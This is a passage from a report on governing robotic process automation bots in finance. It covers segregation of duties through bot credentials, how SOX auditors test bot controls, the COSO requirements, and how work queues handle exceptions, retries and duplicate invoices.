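UiPath patches its cloud service, but customers who run their own servers must install the fixes themselves. This work is continuous, and UiPath's *2024.10.6* (2025) delivered another security update for Orchestrator in October 2025. GSA's playbook sets a target of under 72 hours for patching critical vulnerabilities, which is demanding for a team that must also check that its bots still work afterwards.

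After patching a flaw, an organization should also replace any credential the flaw may have exposed, because a patch doesn't invalidate a password that somebody has already copied. UiPath's *Trust Center* reports that the company revoked and replaced every key it used with Fireworks AI, one of its suppliers, after Fireworks AI confirmed a security incident. UiPath did this although it found no sign that the incident had affected customer data.

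## Segregation of duties when bots do the work

A vault can keep a thief from getting the invoice bot's password, but it can't stop an employee who is authorized to direct the bot from misusing it. Companies have long given the permissions to add suppliers and to pay them to different people, which makes it harder for a clerk to invent a supplier and pay it. When bots hold those permissions, a company also has to consider who controls the bots.

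### How a conflict matrix works

A conflict matrix is a grid with the same list of permissions along the top and down the side. A mark where two permissions meet means nobody may hold both. Deloitte's *Segregation of duties in ERP systems* (ERP systems combine accounting with purchasing and other business functions) gives the classic example of an accounts assistant who can change supplier records and make payments, and so could create a supplier and send the money to themselves.

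For an accounts-payable office, the marked pairs might include:

| First permission | Second permission | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| Create suppliers | Release payments | Invent a supplier and pay it |
| Enter invoices | Release payments | Enter a false invoice and pay it |
| Release payments | Reconcile the bank account | Make an improper payment and hide it |

To run the check, an administrator lists each user's permissions and looks up every pair. Four permissions make six pairs, but 100 make 4,950, so a large company needs software. If a clerk holds a pair marked as a conflict, the company removes one of the permissions. If it can't, it adds a compensating control, another check that makes up for the missing separation. For example, a manager might review every payment the clerk makes.

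The US government's catalog of security controls includes separation of duties as control AC-5. According to the copy on the website Open Security Architecture, the control reduces the risk that people will abuse their authorized privileges without an accomplice, but violations can span several systems. *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, by the accounting firm BDO, notes that a user with no conflict in any single system may still influence several stages of a process. A segregation-of-duties matrix that covers only the accounting system would miss an employee who creates suppliers there and releases payments on the bank's website.

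The check also assumes that people can do only what their own accounts permit. Bots make that assumption unsafe.

### How bots defeat the matrix

The easiest case to detect is a single bot that takes over steps once split between clerks. Protiviti often finds that RPA teams have combined several activities in one automated process to save time and unintentionally created a conflict. If one clerk used to enter invoices and another released payments, a bot that does both needs both permissions. A check against the matrix will flag the bot's account, if the check includes bot accounts. A control can also disappear with no change in permissions, for instance if the second clerk used to compare each invoice with the purchase order and nobody put that comparison in the script. Eulerich and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a bot doesn't weaken or bypass an important control.

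Developers are harder to deal with because a developer may have no permissions in the accounting system, and so pass the segregation-of-duties matrix, yet be able to use all of a bot's rights by changing its script. Anyone who can obtain the bot's password can use those rights too.

An operator may also be able to choose what a bot works on, or when. Protiviti describes a transaction that one person must initiate and another must review. If the reviewer can also start the bot that initiates such transactions, one person is involved in both steps. And if an employee checks all changes to suppliers' bank details at 4 p.m., someone who can change those details and start the payment bot at noon could get the money out before the check.

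### Counting the permissions a person holds through bots

A simple test can bring these indirect permissions into the matrix. It is a proposal made here and does not come from a published standard. A person's effective permissions are their own plus those of every bot whose code or credentials they control. In symbols:

E(person) = P(person) ∪ P(bot 1) ∪ … ∪ P(bot n)

The company combines the permissions that a person holds directly with those held directly by every bot the person controls, then checks the combined list against the conflict matrix. The person fails if the list contains both permissions in any pair that the matrix marks as conflicting.

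Here, a person controls a bot if they can change its production script or use its account without anyone else's agreement. A vault administrator who can read the bot's password therefore controls it, while a developer who can edit only a test copy does not. The orchestrator's administrators may control many bots. SAP's *Well Controlled* (2019) describes a control room where administrators can run and stop bots, manage how they sign in and deploy new ones in production. An administrator with all these rights could effectively hold the permissions of every bot on the platform.

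GSA's identity playbook comes close to this idea. In its hospital example, the sponsor and a security officer confirm that the bot's account creates no separation-of-duties conflict with a human user. GSA doesn't explain how to check for such conflicts, and the combined list would be one way. GSA's separate guide to bot security suggests controls that a system's security plan should discuss in relation to bots, but separation of duties isn't among them.

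A person who controls only a bot's input can't use all of the bot's access, because the script still limits what the bot does. For example, if a bot pays only invoices that somebody else has approved, an operator who chooses which of them to pay first can't make it pay an invented supplier, even if the bot's account permits such a payment.

That part of the bot's power can still be enough for fraud. If a bot creates a supplier from every row of a spreadsheet without checking it, anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can in effect create suppliers. For operators, then, the company should add only the actions they can bring about through their choice of input or timing. This takes more work than copying a list of permissions, because somebody has to understand the script. (It is harder still with language-model agents that pass work to one another.)

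### An example with two bots

Suppose bot A creates suppliers from application forms and bot B releases payments. Each has its own account, but one developer can edit both scripts in production.

| Who or what the company checks | Can create suppliers | Can release payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A's account | Yes | No | Pass |
| Bot B's account | No | Yes | Pass |
| The developer's own account | No | No | Pass |
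| The developer's effective permissions | Yes, through bot A | Yes, through bot B | Conflict |

A developer who maintains two bots could alter their scripts one evening so that one creates a supplier with a friend's bank account and the other pays it, then restore both scripts by morning. The accounting system's log would show two bots doing their usual nightly work. If the system refuses to pay a supplier without an invoice, the developer would also have to alter the invoice bot, but in a small center of excellence the same person may well maintain all three.

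The developer's conflict ends once they can change only one of the two bots on their own. The company then has to check whether anyone else can change both on their own. If the platform administrator can deploy new scripts for both bots, the administrator has the same conflict, however carefully the center divides the bots among its developers.

Segregating duties requires an up-to-date record of who controls what. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020) recommends that programs with more than 20 bots keep a log of developers' credentials and track who works on each part of each bot. Those two records would supply much of the information needed.

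### Custodians with the same access as their bots

The two-bot example shows an advantage of GSA's rule that a custodian should hold access comparable to the bot's. A custodian who changes a bot's password could sign in as the bot, so the bot's permissions belong on the custodian's combined list. If the custodian's own account has the same permissions, the ordinary matrix will include them. An employee who became custodian of both bot A and bot B would then have the forbidden pair of permissions on their own account, where the company would see the conflict and know to appoint two custodians.

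The drawback of this rule is that each payment bot adds another person who can release payments under their own name. The rule is also less useful if a vault changes the bot's password and somebody else releases its script, because the custodian may then have no control over the bot.

It would be better to appoint only custodians who could hold the bot's permissions without a conflict, and to grant those permissions only when the job requires them. GSA doesn't define "comparable", so an agency could do this.

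### Whether a bot without a motive needs the control

When a scripted bot does the work, segregation of duties is meant to guard against fraud by the people who program the bot, run it or look after its passwords. They have motives for fraud, whereas the bot has no use for money. The Federal RPA Community of Practice considers bots less risky than human users from a strict compliance standpoint, because bots can do only what somebody has programmed them to do.

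Segregation of duties also catches honest errors. A clerk who releases a payment may notice that the invoice bot has entered the subtotal instead of the total. A second bot might not, especially if the developer used the same component to read the invoice in both. Even with a separate account, the second bot needs to check the amount against an independent source, such as the purchase order, to catch this error.

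The objection is stronger where no one can change the script or use the account alone. A company could then reasonably let one bot perform two steps that it would assign to different clerks. Two accounts would still be safer, because anyone who stole the password to a single account would get both permissions.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the two steps in separate bots takes little work beyond maintaining a second account. It limits the damage from one stolen password or faulty script, but the developer in the example could still edit both bots. To prevent that, the center can assign the bots to different developers and block each from changing the other's. Vacations are then harder to cover, because the obvious substitute for each developer is the other, who mustn't have access.

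Another remedy is the change-control rule that developers don't release their own scripts. The Community of Practice warns that one person could develop, test and operate a bot within days, and it wants three separate parties to do this work. The administrator who moves a bot into production should have no access to the development environment. Some RPA products have this division built in. Automation Anywhere's *Independent categories for Bot Creators and Bot Runners* (2022) describes an older version of the company's software in which users who can run bots have no access to the machines where developers create them.

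Having an administrator release the developer's changes takes extra time, as the developers at Kämäräinen's company found. It also achieves little if the administrator releases whatever arrives, so somebody other than the developer should read each change first. GSA recommends code reviews at the start and after changes, and its hospital has a reminder to check every six months that a review has taken place. A small center may have nobody else who can read the scripts, and even a good reviewer can miss a well-hidden line of code.

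EY's *Intelligent automation controls and internal audit considerations* (2018), a set of slides from the accounting firm, goes further and recommends that people who work in a process should not be able to create its bots or change what they do. This would stop a payments clerk from rewriting the payment bot, but it conflicts with citizen development, in which business staff build their own bots. EY lets business users give approvals, so a finance officer could still explain the rules and approve the finished bot, but somebody else would have to build it.

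EY would also let only the center of excellence change bots in production or manage their IDs. The center would have to divide these rights among its own members. Otherwise, one member could rewrite a bot and give its account new permissions to match.

For payments, human approval is probably the most reliable remedy. Bot B would prepare the payments, and a person would release them from their own user account. Bot B would not need permission to release payments, so someone who controlled both bots would no longer have the forbidden pair of permissions. The Community of Practice recommends human approval for selected categories of transaction because bots can authorize millions or even billions of dollars, though it accepts that approval makes the process less efficient.

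An approver with 2,000 routine payments to release will probably approve them all. Listing payments to new suppliers or changed bank details first would help. A company could also let the bot release small payments, but the bot would then need the release permission again, and a developer could split a large theft into small payments. The accounting system should therefore enforce both a limit per payment and a daily total, and the developer should not control either.

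### Small teams

An office with one developer can't put most of these remedies in place. The Community of Practice sorts bot programs into four maturity levels and first lists separation of duties as a control at the second, for programs with 5 to 20 bots. Its survey at the time suggested that about 25 of roughly 40 federal organizations were still running pilots or had only a few bots. The number of bots is a poor guide to this risk, because two bots can between them perform duties that should be kept separate. It's still sensible to ask less of a pilot that handles no sensitive data.

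A small team can have transactions reviewed afterward as a compensating control. Protiviti recommends that a bot's business owner monitor its transaction logs for errors and unexpected activity. In the two-bot example, a manager outside the team could compare each new supplier with its application form and each payment with an approved invoice. The manager should get these records directly from the accounting system or the bank, because the developer might be able to alter the bot's reports. AC-5 similarly keeps security staff who administer access from also administering audit functions.

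This review finds a theft only after the money has gone. A daily check gives the company some chance of recovering the payment, but a monthly one may be too late. External auditors will judge for themselves how serious the remaining weakness is.

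## How external auditors treat bots under SOX

Under section 404 of SOX, the management of a listed company must assess its internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. If the auditor finds a serious weakness that management left out, the audit report must describe it.

External auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2007, before most companies had bots, and the text doesn't mention them, so an auditor has to apply general rules about automated controls to the invoice bot. Amendments that take effect in December 2026 don't change the passages on those controls.

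### From the balance sheet to the bot

The auditor starts with the published accounts and works down to the systems behind them. For the invoice bot, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Choose the accounts that could contain a material error, meaning one large enough to affect investors' decisions. Accounts payable, the total that the company owes its suppliers, would often be among them.
2. Decide what has to be true of that total. The debts must be real, none may be missing, and the amounts must be right. Auditors call these statements assertions.
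3. Ask what could go wrong. The bot might skip an invoice, enter one twice or read the wrong amount.
4. Find the controls that would prevent or catch such errors, and choose which to test.
5. Identify the software those controls depend on, and the general controls over that software.

KPMG (2026) presents a similar chain, from a business process to its automated controls, manual controls and key reports, then to the financial applications, and finally to the general controls over access, development, changes and operations. A bot sits between the process and the applications, so an auditor who asks only for a list of accounting systems may not hear about it.

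To understand the process, the auditor will often do a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the company's books. The auditor uses the same documents and systems as the staff and asks staff questions at each important step, which can reveal a missing control. A bot can't answer questions, so the auditor has to ask its developer and the process owner instead, and read whatever they wrote down.

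Protiviti advises companies to document a bot's actions down to the keystroke. It expects auditors to ask how those actions match what a person used to do, and how the bot handles the cases it can't finish. If the developer has left and the documentation is poor, somebody may have to work out the answers from the script.

### Which bots matter to the audit

A bot can affect the accounts in several ways, and each raises a different question:

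| What the bot does | Example | The auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Enters transactions | Records supplier invoices | Would anything catch a wrong or missing entry? |
| Performs a control | Compares each invoice with its purchase order and stops any that don't match | Does the comparison work, and who could switch it off? |
| Produces a report that a control relies on | Lists the night's entries for a manager to review | Is the list complete and accurate? |

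The invoice bot might do all of these. Reports are the easiest to overlook because the control seems to belong to the manager who reads them. But even a careful manager reviewing the bot's list won't find an invoice the bot left off.

The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to test controls whose failure couldn't reasonably lead to a material error, so an auditor can usually ignore a bot that reminds staff to book their vacations. But the size of each transaction is a poor guide to whether a bot matters to the audit, because a bot that enters 30,000 invoices averaging $400 records $12 million in the accounts.

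The auditor may also choose between controls that address the same risk. Suppose the invoice bot compares each invoice with its purchase order, and the accounts staff compare the ledger with suppliers' monthly statements. If the monthly comparison would catch any material error, the auditor can test it instead of the bot's check. A favorable audit opinion therefore doesn't mean that the auditor examined every bot, or even every important one.

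### Testing access, changes and operations

If the auditor wants to rely on the bot, they first test the general controls. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking somebody produces the least, followed by watching the control, inspecting documents and, with the most, performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself, so the auditor can't rely only on a developer's assurance that nobody changes the production script.

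To check access, the auditor would get a list of everyone who can edit the invoice bot's production script, use its account or administer the orchestrator, and compare it with people's jobs and the names of employees who have left. Deloitte's *Refocus your robotic process automation lens* says a bot works with the same security settings as the user whose actions it replicates, so the auditor should also check whether the bot has inherited access it doesn't need. The auditor should look for default passwords too, because Protiviti says it is not uncommon for companies to put bots into use with these still enabled.

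To check how changes were controlled, the auditor needs a complete list of the scripts released during the year. The list should come from the orchestrator or another system that developers can't edit, because a developer who hid a change would also leave it off a manually kept list. The auditor picks some of the releases and, for each one, asks for the request, the test results, the approval and the name of the person who released it. If the system shows 14 releases but the center of excellence has documentation for only 12, someone has to explain the other two.

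Operations testing covers whether the bot ran when it should have and whether anyone dealt with its failures. If the bot stops on December 31 after entering 150 of 200 supplier invoices, the company's recorded year-end liabilities will be too low unless someone enters the rest. The auditor would choose some failed runs and look for evidence that staff finished the work. EY's *Intelligent automation controls and internal audit considerations* recommends that people regularly review error reports and decide what to do next, which would produce such evidence.

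### Why a few tests can cover a year

How much an auditor tests a control depends largely on whether a person or a program performs it. A manager who reviews invoices every morning may be more careful on some days than others, so the auditor has to examine a sample of those reviews, perhaps 25 from across the year, to judge whether the manager usually did them properly.

A fixed script treats the same input in the same way every time. If the invoice bot is supposed to set aside invoices above $5,000, the auditor might try one below the limit, one exactly at it, one above it and one with no purchase order. A correct result in each case is good evidence about every other invoice of the same kind, as long as the script stays the same. EY's slides call this a "test of one", though in practice it means one test for each kind of case. (Two identical invoices might get different treatment from a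 language-model agent, so this reasoning doesn't carry over easily.)

The PCAOB sets no such number. It says that auditors would generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one if the relevant general controls are effective. Auditors therefore test the controls over access and changes first, because without effective general controls, they know only how the script behaved on the day of the test.

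In later years the auditor may not need to repeat even those few tests. Under an approach called benchmarking, the auditor can rely on an earlier test of an entirely automated control if the general controls still work and the control itself hasn't changed. The auditor eventually has to test the control again to set a new baseline.

EY says in its slides that when a bot performs a control, the auditor will assess it much like any other automated control, with some limited general controls for the bot. This is reasonable for an unattended bot with a fixed script, but a bot warrants more caution than a check built into the accounting system, for several reasons.

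Benchmarking is harder to apply to bots partly because the company's own staff can change them. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. A bot's script is much easier to edit. The auditor can still use benchmarking if the orchestrator keeps a reliable record of versions, but if the script changes every month, little of the earlier testing carries forward.

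A bot also depends on things outside its script, such as a screen's layout or a table of approved suppliers. The PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on related files and data, and that a change in the business can make a control ineffective even if nobody has changed the control itself. Its example is a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts, which stops working when credits appear. The invoice bot could fail in the same way. A supplier's credit note for minus $20,000 is below the $5,000 limit, so a simple comparison would let the bot enter it without human review.

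Many controls are only partly automated. For example, a bot might set an invoice aside for a clerk, who decides whether to pay it. The auditor can test the bot's part with a few invoices but needs a larger sample of the clerk's decisions, because the clerk's attention varies.

The auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date, the end of the company's financial year. If the company added the purchase-order check in September, the auditor may be able to count it toward that opinion, since it has been running long enough to test. But to rely on the check when auditing the year's accounts, the auditor needs evidence that it worked for the whole period of reliance, which couldn't begin before September.

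### When the general controls fail

Suppose the auditor discovers that developers could release their own scripts all year. The test invoices still came out right, but they no longer say much about the other nights. The auditor then has a few options, all of them more work:

- Compare the scripts that actually ran with the approved versions, using records that the developers couldn't alter.
- Repeat the bot's check on a sample of invoices from across the year, much as for a manual control.
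- Test another control that would catch the same errors, such as the monthly comparison with suppliers' statements.
- Check more of the invoices themselves.

Checking more invoices can support an opinion on the accounts, but not an opinion that the control works. The PCAOB doesn't allow an auditor to infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the figures, because a faulty control may not have led to an error yet.

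A Liberty Broadband filing (2019) describes how far such a failure can spread. Controls over access to financially significant systems had not operated consistently. Management judged that the automated and manual controls that depended on those systems were also ineffective, because the access problem "could have" affected them. According to the filing, the cause was an inadequate assessment of IT risks, which had contributed to too much reliance on manual controls. The manual controls had seemed to make the IT controls less important, even though they relied on data from the same systems.

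With bots, one failure can affect many processes at once. If the orchestrator's administrators share a password, the auditor may no longer have a basis for relying on any bot the orchestrator runs, even those that are well built and have never made a mistake.

### Grading what the auditor finds

Auditors sort control problems into three grades. The examples here are simplified, since the grade depends on the rest of the company's controls:

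| Grade | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in time | The center of excellence tested a small script change but lost the approval |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Developers can release their own scripts, but another control would catch a material error |
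| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error in time | Developers can release their own scripts, and nothing else would catch a material error |

The grade depends on what could happen, even if no error has occurred. This often surprises managers whose bots have run for years without trouble. They may be right that nobody misused the open access, but the auditor has to judge whether the controls would have stopped or caught any misuse.

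Another control can lower the grade only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose $2 million is material, and a manager reviews every invoice above $50,000. The manager would probably catch one large false invoice, but not a faulty script that overstated 1,000 smaller invoices by $2,500 each, a total of $2.5 million. The monthly comparison with suppliers' statements is more likely to find the faulty script.

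A few missing approvals, a former developer who still has access and a shared account might each be minor. If they all affect accounts payable, the PCAOB also requires the auditor to consider whether together they amount to a material weakness.

Management cannot call the company's internal control effective if there is even one material weakness. The auditor must then give an adverse opinion on internal control, unless restrictions on the work prevent any opinion. The accounts may still be correct, and the auditor may be able to confirm this through extra testing. In that case, investors would read that the figures are fair but the controls behind them are not reliable.

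### Evidence from company filings

Published examples of a material weakness blamed on a bot are hard to find. Companies usually describe the kind of control that failed and say little about the software. In Compliance Week, Appel (2023) reported that the software company Qualtrics had disclosed a material weakness for 2022 in some of its controls over access and changes, and that KPMG had given an adverse opinion on its internal control. The passage Appel quotes doesn't mention bots, so readers can't tell from it whether the company used any.

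Deloitte reports that 61% of the companies that disclosed material weaknesses over a 12-month period had one with a technology component, and that weaknesses involving general IT controls had increased significantly every year since 2021. It names access and change management in particular, and an auditor would test these same controls around a bot. But the figures don't separate bots from other software.

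US companies must disclose material changes to their internal control in their annual and quarterly reports. In *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, Ashraf (2024) searched those disclosures for terms such as "robotic process automation" and "machine learning", and for any word beginning with "automat", then read the matches and identified 422 companies that had introduced automation. In a sample of 25,604 company-years between 2009 and 2019, companies that had introduced automation had 61.8% lower odds of a material weakness, after allowing for differences between companies and between years.

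This is encouraging, but most of the automation may not have been RPA. One of Ashraf's examples is JetBlue's new customer loyalty system, which had automated controls built in. Ashraf notes that companies usually don't describe the technology in detail, which also helps explain why bots are so hard to find in filings.

Before automating, the companies that adopted automation in Ashraf's study were about 22 percentage points more likely to have a material weakness than similar companies that never did. That gap shrank by about 17 points afterward. Many of them were probably repairing a known weakness, and a company that does this tends to hire staff and tighten procedures as well as buy software. Ashraf tested for this alternative explanation and reports that the findings held. Even so, a company with sound controls is unlikely to see nearly as much improvement from a new bot.

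Ashraf also found that audit fees and the number of audit committee meetings rose in the first years after a company automated, then fell. In those later years, investors reacted more negatively when an automated company disclosed a weakness. Ashraf suggests that people watched less closely once the automation seemed to work, so the failures that did occur were more serious. Share prices are an indirect measure of how serious a failure is, and lower fees may partly reflect cheaper testing. Still, the pattern is a reason to check that a bot's script and environment are unchanged before relying on an old test.

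### The 14 requirements in the COSO paper

Auditors have to use the same control framework as the company's management, and the PCAOB gives COSO's as an example. The COSO paper on bots is therefore a natural reference for both, although neither has to follow it. In that paper, Eulerich and colleagues set out 14 requirements in four areas:

| Area | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a bot | 1.1 Check whether existing software can automate the process<br>1.2 Check whether an existing bot can do it<br>1.3 Make sure bots comply with IT rules and standards<br>1.4 Make sure developers are competent and follow governance policies<br>1.5 Identify the bots that are relevant to internal controls |
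| Access and authorization | 2.1 Restrict access to bots' code according to people's jobs<br>2.2 Put password and cybersecurity policies in place |
| Process changes | 3.1 Keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots<br>3.2 Set up a formal process for changing bots<br>3.3 Restrict who can move changes into production |
| IT operations | 4.1 Configure and monitor bots' servers to defined standards<br>4.2 Set up a process for managing incidents<br>4.3 Monitor and log departures from bots' schedules<br>4.4 Document and carry out backup and recovery policies |

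The paper assumes that the company already has strong controls in other areas, so the list covers only what bots add. It also focuses on financial reporting. A company that uses bots to handle patients' records, for example, would have to consider other risks.

The paper then assigns each requirement to one of the five components of COSO's framework. Control activities, the policies and checks that deal with risks directly, get five requirements. Risk assessment gets three, and so does information and communication. The control environment, which covers an organization's structure and standards of conduct, gets two, and monitoring gets one.

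Some of these assignments are odd, such as backup policies under the control environment and password policies under information and communication. The paper acknowledges that some requirements fit in several places, but it lists each only once. The odd placements shouldn't matter much to an external auditor, since the PCAOB tells auditors to choose controls by the risk they address, whatever their label.

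The requirements on access to code, changes and releases are probably the most important for an audit of the accounts, because without them the auditor can't rely on a few tests. Identifying the relevant bots comes before these, since the auditor can't test a bot that nobody mentions. Checking whether existing software could do the job is good management, but it gives the auditor little evidence about whether the invoices are right.

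None of the 14 items on the list directly requires anyone to check a bot's results. A bot could run on schedule, from a secure server, with an approved script, and still enter the tax as the total. Elsewhere, the paper recommends regular functional tests, and a company that uses the list for SOX should treat these as a requirement too.

The list comes from *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles* (2024), a companion to the "dark side" interviews. Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues developed the requirements with a Fortune 500 company, then presented them to 84 professionals at different organizations through interviews and surveys. The participants included internal and external auditors, chief audit executives, accountants and academics. Their feedback suggested that the framework was useful and would suit many organizations.

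This is decent evidence that experienced people find the list sensible and can use it outside the company where it began. It doesn't show that companies following the list make fewer errors or have fewer material weaknesses. As in the "dark side" study, some of those consulted were auditors, who may favor extra controls. Comparing companies before and after they adopted the requirements would give more convincing evidence.

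### Advice from accounting and consulting firms

Deloitte, EY and Protiviti all sell advice on controls, so they have a commercial reason to recommend more of them. The COSO paper has a co-author who works for Deloitte's German risk advisory practice. Deloitte and EY also audit listed companies, so they have a good idea of what auditors ask for.

The firms agree on most of the basics. They want general controls over bots, good documentation and someone to watch for errors. EY and Protiviti also want internal auditors involved before a bot goes into use, when a missing control is cheaper to add.

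The firms' views are compatible but differ in emphasis. EY is the most optimistic about testing. Its 2018 slides suggest that a few tests can establish whether a bot receives complete data, processes it accurately and calculates correctly, with only limited general controls for the bot itself. Protiviti worries more about those general controls because it often sees companies neglect them. A manager who read only EY's slides might underestimate the work needed before anyone can rely on those few tests.

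Deloitte focuses more on what happens after a bot fails. It advises management to consider the nature and size of the failure and any changes in the source data, and then to review the policies that governed the bot's development. If the invoice bot misread one supplier's totals, the company would repair the script, find every affected invoice and ask why the tests had missed the problem. An auditor assessing the severity of the failure would want much the same information.

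More recent guidance treats bots and AI together. A KPMG handbook (2024) calls both "Intelligent Tools" and has a chapter on general IT controls for them. This lets companies keep one set of rules, but testing a fixed script only a few times still requires a separate justification for each tool.

The PCAOB has been slower to address bots. In an undated blog post, Protiviti noted that the board had said little publicly about treating RPA under SOX, and expected this to change. In 2024 Ashraf described a continuing debate over whether and how to adapt standards to automation. The PCAOB's standard on internal control still has no rule specific to bots, so two competent auditors could reasonably ask for different evidence about the same bot.

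Deloitte advises companies to meet the external auditor early and to keep meeting as the program develops. The advice is therefore worth following, even though Deloitte has an interest in such meetings. A company that waits until the end of the year may find that its auditor wants a record of every script release since January, but the orchestrator has already deleted the older records.

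## Work queues and the routing of exceptions to people

An auditor who tests how the invoice bot runs will ask what happened to the invoices it couldn't finish. The auditor can look in the work queue, a list of items (here, invoices) that an orchestrator hands to bots one at a time while recording each item's status. The bot finishes most of the invoices, and people handle the rest.

### One invoice in the queue

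A script that reads the mailbox adds each invoice to the queue, with its data and usually a reference such as the invoice number. The item stays there until the invoice bot requests its next item. The orchestrator then marks the item as taken, so that a second machine running the same bot can't pick it up. The bot types the invoice into the accounting system and reports success or failure.

UiPath has different names for these stages from those in Blue Prism's *Work queues*, a help page from the vendor whose software O2 used:

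| Stage | UiPath | Blue Prism |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a bot | New | Pending, or Deferred until a set time |
| A bot is working on it | In Progress | Locked |
| Finished | Successful | Complete |
| Not finished | Failed | Exception |
| The bot stopped without reporting a result | Abandoned, after about 24 hours | May stay Locked until a person unlocks it |

If the bot's machine crashes at 2 a.m. with an invoice half entered, UiPath may not mark the item as abandoned until the following night, so the clerk who checks for failures in the morning won't see it. Blue Prism's *Queue management* warns that an item may stay locked after a process fails. But *Introduction to Queue Management in Blue Prism* (VanamalaSrinivas, 2026) describes locks that release automatically after a crash and leave the item marked as an exception. A team should test which of these its version of Blue Prism does.

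The products also choose the next item differently. UiPath puts items with a deadline first, sorted by priority and then by deadline, so a low-priority invoice with a deadline goes ahead of a high-priority invoice without one. An administrator can have the queue give every new item a deadline, such as two hours after it arrives, but this also sets the item's priority to High. Blue Prism sorts by a priority number and then by order of arrival. Lower numbers go first and a blank counts as zero, so an invoice that nobody prioritized goes ahead of one marked 1.

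### Business and system exceptions

A business exception is a case the rules do not allow the bot to finish, such as an invoice without a purchase order. A system exception, which UiPath calls an application exception, is a technical failure, such as a frozen screen, after which the task may succeed on another attempt.

Only system exceptions are worth retrying automatically. UiPath gives the example of a bot that copies phone numbers into a financial application. If the application freezes, a retry may work, but a phone number with a missing digit will still be incomplete. Retrying that item uses up the bot's time and delays telling a person about the problem.

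UiPath therefore doesn't retry business exceptions by default, and ServiceNow's RPA Hub automatically retries only application exceptions, according to *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub*. Blue Prism's queues retry nothing by default. If an administrator turns retries on, they cover any item marked with an exception according to the official help, but only system exceptions according to VanamalaSrinivas. The difference matters less if developers use Blue Prism's templates, which retry inside the script. A reply in *Automatic Retry on Exception Behaviour* (2017), a thread on the vendor's forum, calls the queue's own retry setting a leftover from before the product had proper exception handling.

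The developer decides which kind of exception the script reports and can easily choose the wrong one. If the bot searches for a supplier and no record appears within 30 seconds, a developer might have it report "supplier not found", a business exception, and a clerk would then look into a supplier who has been on file for years. Blue Prism's *Exception Handling Training Guide* (2015) recommends that the script look for each message the application might show, such as "record not found" or "record locked by another user". If none of them appears, the script should report a system exception, because it has detected only a timeout.

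Some failures are unrelated to the item being processed. If the accounting system is down, a bot that keeps going will mark the whole night's invoices as failed. The same guide suggests stopping the bot and alerting an administrator if, say, three cases in a row fail for the same technical reason.

### A batch of 1,000 invoices

Suppose the invoice bot works through 1,000 invoices in a night, of which 30 raise business exceptions and 20 fail for technical reasons. The bot may retry each technical failure twice, and each retry succeeds 80% of the time. (These figures are invented for the example.)

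| | Business exceptions | System failures | Total unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attempt | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After one retry | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| After two retries | 30 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

About 31 cases are left for people. At six minutes each, they take about three hours, compared with five if the bot never retried. The first retry saves 96 minutes of work and the second about 19. A third would save less than four minutes, so allowing many more would help little, although UiPath's *Managing Queues in Orchestrator* gives a maximum of 50 retries.

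The calculation assumes that each retry succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the accounting system stays frozen for ten minutes, two retries within one minute will both fail. Blue Prism's guide suggests that developers consider deferring a failed item before retrying it.

### Retries that enter an invoice twice

A bot can report a failure even though the transaction went through. For example, it may click "Save", and the accounting system may record the invoice but freeze before it shows a confirmation. The script then reports a system exception for an invoice that is already in the books.

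Suppose the accounting system had already saved the invoice in 5 of the 20 technical failures. The bot doesn't detect this, so it enters those invoices again. With two retries, 96% of them will go through, which leaves the company with about five duplicates. The queue then lists the five invoices as successful, so they are unlikely to be among the 31 cases that people examine. The company may pay five bills twice unless the accounting system rejects the second entry or the person approving payments notices the duplicate.

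Blue Prism's guide has a category for this, "System Exception Try Once". If the bot fails at a step such as clicking a confirm button, it must not try again, and a person has to check whether the update went through. *Automatic Error Handling*, from the workflow software vendor Appian, has a similar rule that allows a retry only when no data has changed. In the example, sending those five invoices to people would raise the total to about 36 cases and add roughly half an hour of work. The real figure would probably be higher, because a person would have to check every failure at the save step, even if nothing was saved.

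A cheaper remedy is for the bot to check a unique reference before each write:

1. The bot combines the supplier's number with the invoice number, because two suppliers may both have an invoice 1001.
2. It searches the accounting system for that combination.
3. If the invoice is already there with the same amount, the bot marks the item as complete and enters nothing. If the amount is different, it sends the item to a person.
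4. If the invoice isn't there, the bot enters it and then searches again to confirm that it was saved.

With this check, the bot would find all five invoices when it retried and create no duplicates, and people would still have only about 31 cases to handle. The bot should also check before its first attempt, since a supplier may have sent the same invoice twice or a clerk may already have entered it by hand.

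The bot has to search for an existing entry in the accounting system. UiPath can require unique references within a queue, but it checks them only when a script adds an item, and the check ignores retried and deleted items. This stops the mailbox script from queuing an invoice twice, but it doesn't stop a bot from entering a queued invoice twice. UiPath also advises against deleting the first item in a chain of retries, because the queue can then no longer check its reference. An administrator who deletes old failures could therefore allow the same invoice to be queued again.

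The search can still miss a duplicate. Two machines might search at the same moment and both find nothing, or the bot might read "INV-1001" on one copy and "INV 1001" on another. An accounting system that rejects repeated references solves the first problem, and stripping out spaces and punctuation solves most of the second.

Some retry settings make duplicates more likely. UiPath can automatically retry abandoned items, but the bot handling such an item never reported a result and may already have saved the invoice. Retries can also multiply when scripts are nested. Blue Prism's guide warns that three nested scripts with three attempts each will make 27 attempts in all. If each attempt saved the invoice and then froze, the company would have 27 copies.

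### What the reviewer sees and decides

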